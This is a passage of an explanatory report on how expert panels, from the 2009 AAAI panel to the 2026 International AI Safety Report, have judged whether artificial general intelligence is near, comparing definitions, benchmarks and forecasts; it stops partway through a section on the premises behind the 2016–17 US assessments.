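# Expert assessments of whether artificial general intelligence is near, and what they rest on

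## What artificial general intelligence is and who judges whether it is near

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The term usually refers to a possible future machine, and organisations word the definition differently. Since 2008, scientific societies, governments and international organisations have convened expert groups that have considered, among other things, whether AGI is near. Some of these groups have also advised on how much attention the prospect deserves.

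AGI differs from two kinds of AI that already exist. *Narrow AI* is a system for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or labelling images. *General-purpose AI* is a model that can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each; the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) warned against confusing general-purpose AI with AGI, because several existing models already met its definition of general-purpose AI, while AGI remained a "potential future AI". The middle category, general-purpose AI, is fairly new. The US National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) used only the categories of narrow and general AI, and described a "broad chasm" between them.

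### How current systems work

Nearly all leading AI systems come from *machine learning*. In the older "expert system" approach, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote their rules into code. Machine learning starts from data instead. In the National Science and Technology Council's description, the practitioner sets part of the data aside as a test set and chooses a mathematical model with adjustable parameters. An objective function scores how well any setting of the parameters fits the rest of the data, and training is the search for a setting with a high score. The test set shows whether the trained model also works on data not used in training. In *deep learning*, the model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on the result. The parameters are mostly the strengths of the connections between units.

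A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. This training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Developers then refine the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions to mathematical problems that a program can check. In 2019 the most advanced LLM, GPT-2, could not reliably write a coherent paragraph and sometimes failed to count to ten. Five years later, Bengio noted, its successors were writing short computer programs and scoring highly on university entrance exams.

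Much of that improvement came from *scaling*, which means using more computing power, data and parameters with broadly the same method. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it roughly 3,000 times. Researchers have found that performance rises predictably with compute, and this "scaling law" has held while models grew by six orders of magnitude. It is an observed regularity and could break down. It also predicts technical measures of performance, which may tell little about how useful a model is. More recently, developers have also scaled *inference*, letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem and write out intermediate steps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes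 whether scaling can lead all the way to AGI as arguably the central disagreement in the field.

Researchers track progress with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test tasks used to score and compare systems. A benchmark stops being useful when it reaches *saturation*, the point at which the leading systems all score too high to be told apart. This can happen quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, the best systems scored under 2% in 2024. By September 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, had declared its hardest tier saturated, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" Scores can also mislead if the questions have leaked into the training data, and Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better on tests than in ordinary work.

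### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They can work as *agents*, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems also do original mathematics. OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026). Methods for aligning and monitoring such systems are still imperfect.

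Even recent judgements have to be checked against these facts. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not perform. The list included solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight, which was out of date for mathematics within the year. It also included carrying out multi-day projects independently, and that judgement now looks much less certain. Two other entries were household work by robots and writing without false statements at very high reliability. A proof about waves does not show whether AI can do either.

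### Who makes the assessments

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened the earliest of the panels discussed here. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarises the panel's findings from months of discussion by email and phone and a meeting at Asilomar, California. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the origins of the Stanford University study of the same name, known as AI100, to this panel. AI100 has published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) and *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021).

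Two assessments came from within or close to the US government. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, wrote one. JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, wrote the other, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, for the Department of Defense. AAAI convened a second presidential panel on the subject, and AAAI (2025) reports the panel's conclusions and a survey of the society's community.

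The international reports originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Forecasting Research Institute instead collects numerical forecasts from AI experts and from *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the July 2026 preliminary report of a newer body, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

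| Body | Year | Sponsor | Membership | Headline judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel under Horvitz and Selman | 2008–2009 | AAAI | 25 participants, mostly AI researchers | Radical outcomes, such as an "intelligence explosion", have a low likelihood |
| AI100, first report | 2016 | Stanford University | 17 experts | No machine has lasting goals of its own, and none is likely to soon |
| National Science and Technology Council | 2016 | The White House | Officials from 20 departments and agencies, plus White House offices | AGI will not arrive for at least decades |
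| JASON | 2017 | US Department of Defense | Independent scientists | No present signs of a revolution in AGI |
| AI100, second report | 2021 | Stanford University | 17 experts | Remarkable progress, still far short of human-like intelligence |
| AAAI panel | 2025 | AAAI | President and 24 researchers; 475 survey respondents | Most respondents doubt that scaling current approaches will yield AGI |
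| International AI Safety Report, under Bengio | 2025 | Governments at the Bletchley summit; UK secretariat | 96 experts; nominees of 30 countries, the OECD, EU and UN | Progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid |
| Second edition, Bengio and colleagues | 2026 | As above | Over 100 experts; nominees of 29 countries, the OECD, EU and UN | By 2030, anything from stagnation to AI that exceeds human cognitive performance is plausible |
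| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasts used in the 2026 report | Non-profit institute | AI experts and superforecasters | A sharp acceleration of AI progress in the next few years is unlikely |

These groups share many members. Of the 25 people listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, seven also sat on the society's 2025 panel, including Horvitz and Selman, and five served on the 2016 AI100 panel. Ed Felten co-chaired the subcommittee that developed the NSTC report and was later a senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report. Bengio, who chairs the international series, contributed to AAAI's 2025 chapter on AGI. When several of these bodies agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of bodies suggests, because some people are counted more than once.

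The mix of people is also lopsided by affiliation and location. In the AAAI survey, 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, though companies build the leading models. Just over half were in North America. The international panel draws on more countries, but the United States, which nominated a member for the 2025 report, is missing from the 2026 list.

### Four different claims

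People who say "experts think AGI is far off" may mean that it does not exist now, that it will not arrive before some date, that current methods will not produce it, or that governments do not need to address it. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

In its best-known sentence, JASON reported "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI" amid the rapid progress of narrow systems. This described research in early 2017 and did not predict when AGI would arrive. News coverage went further, with headlines such as ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. JASON had invited some of this by calling fears of an existential threat at best "uninformed", a description repeated in Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. Still, an absence of signs in one year can rule out a later threat only if signs would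 appear long before AGI does.

The clearest claim about a date is in the covering letter to the NSTC report, where the president's science adviser John Holdren and the chief technology officer Megan Smith judged it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years. That period runs to 2036, so it is too early to tell whether they were right.

According to TechSpot, 76% of respondents to AAAI's 2025 survey thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. This is a view about methods, and a respondent could hold it and still expect a new technique to produce AGI within five years. Concluding that AGI is far off also requires an estimate of how long the missing ideas will take to find. Some sceptics supply part of that estimate by arguing that current architectures may also be unable to invent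 their successors, a position that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes as a particularly strong form of the doubt about scaling. If they are wrong, and today's systems can speed up the search for their own replacements, the shortcomings of current methods are weak evidence that AGI is far off.

The National Science and Technology Council concluded that fears about a future AGI far more intelligent than people "should have little impact" on government policy at the time. It argued mainly that the government should take almost exactly the same measures in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, by addressing the security, privacy and safety risks already visible and funding research on the longer-term ones. This argument did not depend on when AGI would arrive. A critic could accept the council's date but reject its conclusion,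 for instance because some preparations take decades. Someone who expected AGI much sooner could still accept the conclusion if the same measures would work in either case.

### Why "near" needs a date and a probability

Assessors often use "near-term" for roughly the next ten years, but a forecast also needs a probability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the milestone "could come as early as 2026" (Fortune, 2025). His statement is compatible with a 60% chance or a 2% chance, and it would not be proved wrong if 2026 ended without the milestone being reached. Verbal probabilities such as the NSTC's "very unlikely" are a little better, although one reader may take the phrase to mean a 1% chance and another a 10% chance. A range of dates is also imprecise if it doesn't show how many experts hold each view. In a footnote, the NSTC reported that expert opinion on the arrival of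 AGI ranged from 2030 to centuries away, but it did not say how many experts expected it around 2030, which was well within its own 20-year period.

A useful *timeline* gives the probability that AGI will arrive by each date. People often report only the *median forecast*, the year by which that probability reaches 50%, and this can leave out what matters most to a planner. For example, two forecasters might both give 2045 as their median, while one puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at 3% and the other puts it at 25%. A ministry that plans ten years ahead could reasonably ignore the possibility under the first forecast but hardly under the second.

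The event being forecast needs as much care as the date. The 2026 international report contains four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from a halt in progress to systems comparable to human-level remote workers. All four are labelled "plausible" but none has a probability, so they can help a government prepare for different futures but not judge which is most likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that the median AI expert answered 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

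## How assessments tell general intelligence from narrow AI

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. That month, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), Google DeepMind opened an institute to debate what should follow AGI, which the company described as close but not yet here. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

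Nobody can check a claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near without a definition of AGI. Definitions differ over which tasks count, whose performance sets the standard and whether a machine needs goals of its own. AGI had arrived by 2023 under the most generous definition, but today's models may be years away from meeting the strictest.

### The definitions of 2016 and 2017

The National Science and Technology Council defined general AI as a "notional future" system whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". By this definition, a machine that falls short of a person on one important kind of cognitive task is not general AI, however well it does on the others.

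In a footnote, the council described narrow AI as a collection of separate problems, each of which engineers solved with some shared tools plus algorithms made for that problem. Because every application seemed to need its own methods, the council judged it infeasible to generalise any single solution. A program that searches chess positions, for example, contains nothing about French grammar, so improving it does not help with translation.

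That was a fair description of the systems of 2016, but it depended on how people built them. A large language model learns translation, programming and chemistry in one training run, with one set of parameters. Developers achieved this by training the model to predict text, a task that draws on nearly every subject people write about, rather than by generalising a translation program. The result fits neither of the council's two categories, because it is far too broad to be narrow AI and may still fall short of a person in important ways.

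JASON borrowed Wikipedia's wording to define an AGI as a machine that could "perform any intellectual task that a human being can". It also described such machines as "capable of sustaining long-term goals and intent". But it used the same term for a research area with little funding and few researchers. This is confusing because the people working under the label "AGI" might make little progress while mainstream deep learning moved towards general-purpose systems. JASON did consider the effect of deep learning, and thought that it "may impact AGI only modestly".

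The mention of goals led JASON to distinguish two meanings of "autonomy". In the first, a machine has something like free will and sets its own goals, as people do. In the second, which is closer to "automatic", it follows rules, possibly complex ones, in response to what its sensors detect. The Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry robot designed for the Korean demilitarised zone, can demand a password and shoot a person who gets it wrong. JASON considered it autonomous only in the second sense, and said such weapons were "not even a small step" towards machines with goals of their own.

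The distinction keeps people from assuming that a lethal machine must be intelligent, but it fits the AI agents of 2026 less well. A person gives the agent its goal, but nobody writes the rules by which it divides the work into steps, picks tools and recovers from errors. OpenAI's 2018 charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind. They treat it as a choice for designers and users, who could restrict even a very capable AGI to the role of a tool.

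### Chess, Go and the moving boundary

One of JASON's formal findings was that AI successes keep shifting the boundary between existing AI and hoped-for AGI, and will continue to do so. Chess is the usual example. People once thought it demanded subtle human strategy, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with modest chess knowledge and an enormous amount of fast, blind search.

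Attention moved to Go, a board game with far more possible positions. Soon after Kasparov's defeat, the *New York Times* reported that beating a human Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It combined neural networks, search and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. JASON saw no breakthrough in general machine cognition. The National Science and Technology Council described a similar habit across the field, in which people think a problem requires AI until someone solves it, and then regard the solution as routine data processing.

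It was reasonable to reconsider chess and Go as tests of general intelligence, although enthusiasts call this moving the goalposts. People had expected the games to require general intelligence because human players use theirs. Deep Blue won at chess but could do nothing else, so chess had been a poor test. This defence is weaker when a single model passes many unrelated tests, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a version that still applies, made by the AI researcher François Chollet. He holds that, with enough training data, a developer can produce skill at a task without producing any general ability to reason.

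JASON also gave an example of a task beyond narrow AI: looking at a photograph of an accordion player and discussing whether a bystander would put money in the musician's tip bag. No system of the time could do this, but the group found no "clear, bright line" between it and what computer vision could already do. It thought deep learning might be able to answer such questions if given a large enough record of human activity. General-purpose models that accept images now routinely handle questions of this kind, using roughly that approach.

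Fixing a test in advance would stop the boundary from moving. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists several possible tests. In the "robot college student test", a robot must enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and earn a degree. The "employment test" of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson requires machines to do the jobs that people are paid for. More recently, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Morris and colleagues had doubts about an earlier list of five tasks by Marcus, because failure at some of them might show that a system is not an AGI, but success at all five might not be enough to show that it is one.

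### A third category between narrow and general

Language models are hard to classify if every system must be either narrow or general. ChatGPT is plainly not a single-purpose tool, but calling it general would imply that it is the equal of a person. The International AI Safety Report avoided this problem by covering general-purpose AI, a category that sets no minimum level of skill. Governments can therefore examine the abilities and risks of models already on sale without first agreeing whether those models are AGI or when AGI will come.

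Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two prominent AI researchers, argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs. They considered generality the key property and thought the models had enough of it, since they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in many languages and pick up new tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but thought that it has to come with a standard of performance. They replied that a model that writes code and does mathematics has breadth, but does not yet perform well enough across it if its answers aren't reliably correct.

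"Levels of AGI" classifies systems by performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks at which it reaches a given standard. Above the "Emerging" level, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

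| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 (2023) |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None at publication |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
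| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; this would be "artificial superintelligence" |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the best language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the models "Emerging AGI" overall. They thought Competent AGI came closest to what many earlier writers had meant by AGI. The scheme leaves out physical tasks but includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A machine qualifies by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it, because laws and customs might keep people from deploying a capable system.

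The scheme does not specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass, so two careful assessors could rate the same model differently. Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, and left the figure to future research. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a finer scale of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the Google DeepMind scheme treats generality as binary, and instead defined five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

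### From levels to measured profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026 by a Google DeepMind team (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties and proposes testing AI on each. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech or movement, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give the AI and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions and report, for each faculty, the percentage of people the AI outperforms.

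The published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so models may have seen the answers in training.

They also changed the comparison group from adults skilled at the task, in the 2023 scheme, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, in the 2026 one. Suppose the task is to translate a letter from Polish. The median skilled adult reads Polish well, but in most countries the median adult cannot read it at all. A machine that translates clumsily would therefore fall below the 50th percentile on the older standard and far above it on the newer one.

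### Ten domains and one score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reduced the question of whether an AI has general intelligence to a single number. They defined an AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental skills. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, AI researchers had largely ignored this literature, even though it contains a definition of general intelligence.

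The scheme assigns 10 points to each of ten domains and divides those points among narrower abilities. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2 points each. The assessor adds up the points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
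| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing accounted for 19 of the 30 points gained. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what they have recently learned. If such a model were shown a film at the weekend, it could not discuss the plot a few days later unless someone gave it the information again.

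The scoring rule has drawn criticism for letting strengths hide a gap like this. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% and still have a disabling "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which does not fit a total that simply adds up the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that this total is an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5 would drop from 57% to 0%.

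Assessors also disagree about whether a model's tools should count towards its generality. Developers often make up for a model's missing memory by feeding it long records of earlier work or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the complete system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that this oddly implies a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, but they doubt that testers can still separate a model from the software around it. They might therefore credit an agent that keeps good notes with a functioning memory system, while Hendrycks and colleagues might not.

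### Typical people and exceptional ones

"As capable as a person" also does not specify which person. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped coin the term AGI, distinguishes three stages, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. The third stage, superintelligence, exceeds full AGI.

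In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus objected to Legg's use of "AGI" for a machine that outperforms a typical person on virtually all everyday tasks. He called this "a subtle redefinition that dramatically moves the goal posts", and said that he and Legg had used the term differently in public a year earlier. Definitions can therefore also change in ways that make AGI easier to reach. An online essay, *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, makes the opposite complaint, that some definitions demand too much. People vary so much that a machine able to do anything any human can do would surpass every individual human. Which definition is right depends on the purpose. A labour ministry has reason to focus on typical workers, whereas someone worried about a sudden acceleration of science should focus on exceptional ones.

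*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has proposed a test of exceptional ability, the "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test's advantage is that the system could not have memorised the answer. But it tests only one kind of brilliance, so a machine might pass and still be very bad at planning a holiday. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because the surviving writings from before 1911 amount to a small fraction of the text that today's models learn from.

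### One model under four definitions

GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Huang's announcement, shows how far these definitions diverge. (OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.)

By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, the models of 2023 were general enough to count as AGI, so a much stronger and more versatile model does too.

Under "Levels of AGI", Astra has a good but not conclusive case for Competent. The AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is useful evidence about learning new tasks because it compares Astra with people. OpenAI also reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but that score does not measure how many skilled adults Astra would beat. Even with a full set of percentiles, the assessor would still have to decide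 which tasks make up "most" cognitive tasks.

The ten-domain definition gives a less favourable result. Astra's most celebrated scores are in mathematics and abstract reasoning. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and 7 out of 10 in reasoning, so further gains in those two domains could raise its 2025 total only from 57% to 60%. The remaining 40 points would have to come from memory, vision, hearing, speed and the other domains where GPT-5 lost points. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. There is no basis for saying that Astra has reached 100% until someone tests it on every domain.

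The Einstein Test cannot be used to assess Astra, because Astra was trained on text about general relativity. The nearest substitute would be for Astra to make a major discovery itself. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. But an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society points out that when several systems achieve something together, any one of them could not necessarily do it alone.

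These verdicts range from a clear yes to no answer at all, and better test scores would not resolve their disagreement. An assessor who reports only whether AGI has arrived is mostly reporting which definition they chose.

### Whether AGI is a coherent target

Some critics see this spread of verdicts as a reason to drop the concept. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argued in 2025 that AGI is too confused an idea to guide policy, partly because nobody agrees on what the term means. He also thinks the idea is mistaken because it treats intelligence as an unlimited, all-purpose capacity and credits machines with human-like goals and drives.

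Definitions of AGI vary widely, which supports the complaint about its meaning. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from flexible intelligence about as reliable as a person's to an AI better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. The evaluation group METR notes that others are purely economic. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this threshold, arguing that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) describes how the term's meaning shifted once people used it outside technical papers.

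A panel can resolve this kind of disagreement, at least within its own assessment, by stating which tasks it means, which people it is comparing machines with and what result would count. Morris and colleagues designed their levels partly to place rival definitions on one scale, with the claim of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig at Emerging and OpenAI's charter near Exceptional. Most of the newer definitions concern what a system can do and do not require desires, consciousness or human-like thought. Mueller's criticism about projecting human drives onto machines applies more directly to JASON's phrase "long-term goals and intent".

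The objection to a single all-purpose capacity is harder to answer. GPT-5 scores 57% overall, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, which does not look like one general ability at 57% of a person's level. Hendrycks and colleagues name several kinds of AI that could matter strategically before or after AGI arrives, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can carry out all of AI research without human help. A government could ask experts about each of these. The answers would be useful even to someone who agrees with Mueller, and experts could give them without deciding whether the system is generally intelligent.

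## Why US panels concluded by 2017 that AGI was decades away

Between September 2016 and January 2017, three US expert bodies published assessments of AI, and none thought AGI was near. The first assessment came from a Stanford University panel, the second from the National Science and Technology Council in the White House, and the third from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Department of Defense. They gave much the same reasons, several of which stopped being true within a few years. The clearest forecast in the three assessments extends to 2036 and may still prove right.

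### A sceptical panel in 2009

Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, had commissioned an earlier panel in 2008 to study the field's long-term future. Its terms of reference, as Horvitz and Selman published them, covered the "nature and timing" of possible successes, including machines with human-level abilities, but its interim report of August 2009 gives no date. The panel doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or a large-scale loss of control over machines. It suggested that AI researchers explain to the public why they felt comfortable. Some members wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly, which would have made its likelihood easier to judge.

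The field's slow progress was a major reason for this calm. The chairs chose to hold the panel's meeting at Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. But the biologists had just acquired a powerful new technique and had to act quickly, while AI researchers, according to Horvitz and Selman, openly described their progress as somewhat disappointing.

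Five years later, Selman reported in the slides *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers now thought progress was accelerating dramatically. The main reason was that machine perception had begun to work. Researchers had spent decades writing programs that could plan and reason, assuming that something else would supply a description of the surroundings. Neural networks could now supply that description. Selman added that the field had not predicted this advance, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks before it came.

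### Three assessments in five months

Horvitz and his wife Mary then endowed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), GeekWire reported. Its standing committee asked 17 experts, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), covers eight areas of life, such as transport, healthcare and education, and leaves out military uses. Nobody had asked the panel when AGI would arrive, but it commented on the subject to correct the picture of AI in films and the press. It found "no cause for concern" about an imminent threat to humankind, and wrote that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not possible.

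The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called that last remark controversial in an article reposted by the website gotcha!, and said that some AI researchers found it too pessimistic. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed that there was no imminent threat but questioned whether the panel's outlook was too optimistic. Tegmark's objection was fair, because a claim about what is possible at any time needs much more support than a claim about the next 15 years, and a study of city life in 2030 was unlikely to provide it.

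The White House gathered opinion more widely. It chartered a subcommittee on AI in May 2016 and held five public workshops by early July, on law, social good, emerging topics, safety and economic effects. More than 2,000 people attended, and the White House received another 161 responses in writing. Leading researchers told officials they expected rapid progress to continue but saw "no clear path toward General AI". The National Science and Technology Council went further in its report that October, stating that it shared the consensus of private-sector experts that AGI would not arrive "for at least decades". The covering letter described AGI within 20 years as "very unlikely".

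The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering requested JASON's study. In the statement of work, the Defense Department assumed that the military needed AGI. It wrote that existing robots performed reasonably well in structured settings but poorly in open and uncertain ones, so the department "must develop the science base" for general machine intelligence. JASON heard 17 briefings on three days in June and July 2016. Two came from the sponsor. Of the other fifteen speakers, nine worked at universities, five at government agencies and military laboratories, and one, Peter Norvig, at Google. None came from OpenAI or DeepMind, the two best-known laboratories whose declared aim was AGI.

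Six of the fifteen talks had general or human-level AI in their titles, including Honglak Lee's "Deep Learning and General Intelligence", John Laird's "The Cognitive Architecture Approach to General Artificial Intelligence" and the final briefing, Russell's "Prospects for General Intelligence". JASON therefore heard from people who took AGI seriously as a research goal. It did not publish what they said. It stated that the speakers had shaped its perspective but bore no responsibility for its findings, so Russell's briefing does not imply that he endorsed the report.

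### The Pentagon's four questions

The sponsor put four yes-or-no questions about the state of AGI research, and JASON answered them in an appendix.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Have researchers made the breakthroughs needed for a general system that acquires and organises knowledge? | Generally no. Progress is enormous but continues one domain at a time. |
| Can they create elements of general intelligence for reasoning, planning and problem solving in large, uncertain, open domains? | Deep learning works in some open domains, most notably for self-driving vehicles in cities, but this is not the result of creating elements of general intelligence. |
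| Does the science of social cognition make it possible to build systems that (a) earn users' trust and (b) represent users' goals and plans? | (a) No. (b) There is considerable potential, subject to problems of reliability. |
| Can people trust AI agents to perform correctly, and can they verify that they will? | Verification is immature at present. |

The questions were about which ingredients of AGI existed in 2016, so the answers describe that year and don't forecast when AGI will arrive. The second answer concerns city driving, which had seemed to be an open, uncertain problem that required general intelligence. When deep learning appeared to be solving it, JASON concluded that it had not required general intelligence after all. That may have been correct, but by the same reasoning no individual application could have counted as a step towards AGI, which would have made it hard for any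 single success to change the group's mind.

The report ends with six recommendations and eleven findings, most of which concern deep learning, its hardware and its data. JASON found that AGI was "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to the military, and that using AI to augment human performance was closer to being achieved. It therefore advised the department to give human augmentation significant support and to keep its AGI research portfolio "modest", since AGI was not a rapidly advancing area. JASON gave this advice although the report's sponsor had suggested that versatile machines required a science of AGI.

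This advice has held up better than many of the reasons for it. The group largely used "AGI" to mean a small research speciality that went by that name. Its first recommendation was to track and invest in the fastest-moving parts of AI, including deep learning, and to employ people who understood them. A department that followed both recommendations would have spent little on projects labelled AGI while still tracking the research that led to today's general-purpose models.

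Readers could easily miss that JASON had not estimated how far away sentient machines were. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists placed them "somewhere far over the horizon" and perhaps permanently in the realm of fiction. Steven Aftergood, who wrote about the study for the federation, told Motherboard that JASON's reports do not set policy but are often influential.

### The shared argument

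No one report sets out the whole case for thinking AGI distant. Put together, the three contain an argument with four premises:

1. Progress in AI is specific to each domain.
2. Researchers have tried for decades to extend narrow methods into general ones and have made little headway.
3. Deep learning, the source of the recent successes, depends on large labelled data sets and is unreliable.
4. Earlier optimism about AI was wrong.

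The panels inferred from these premises that AGI was not near. The premises did not guarantee this, because someone could have discovered a general method the next year, but they could still make it probable if they were true and likely to stay true.

### Progress in one domain at a time

All three bodies said that AI advanced one domain at a time. According to AI100, each application typically required years of specialised research and "careful, unique construction". This was accurate for the products of 2016.

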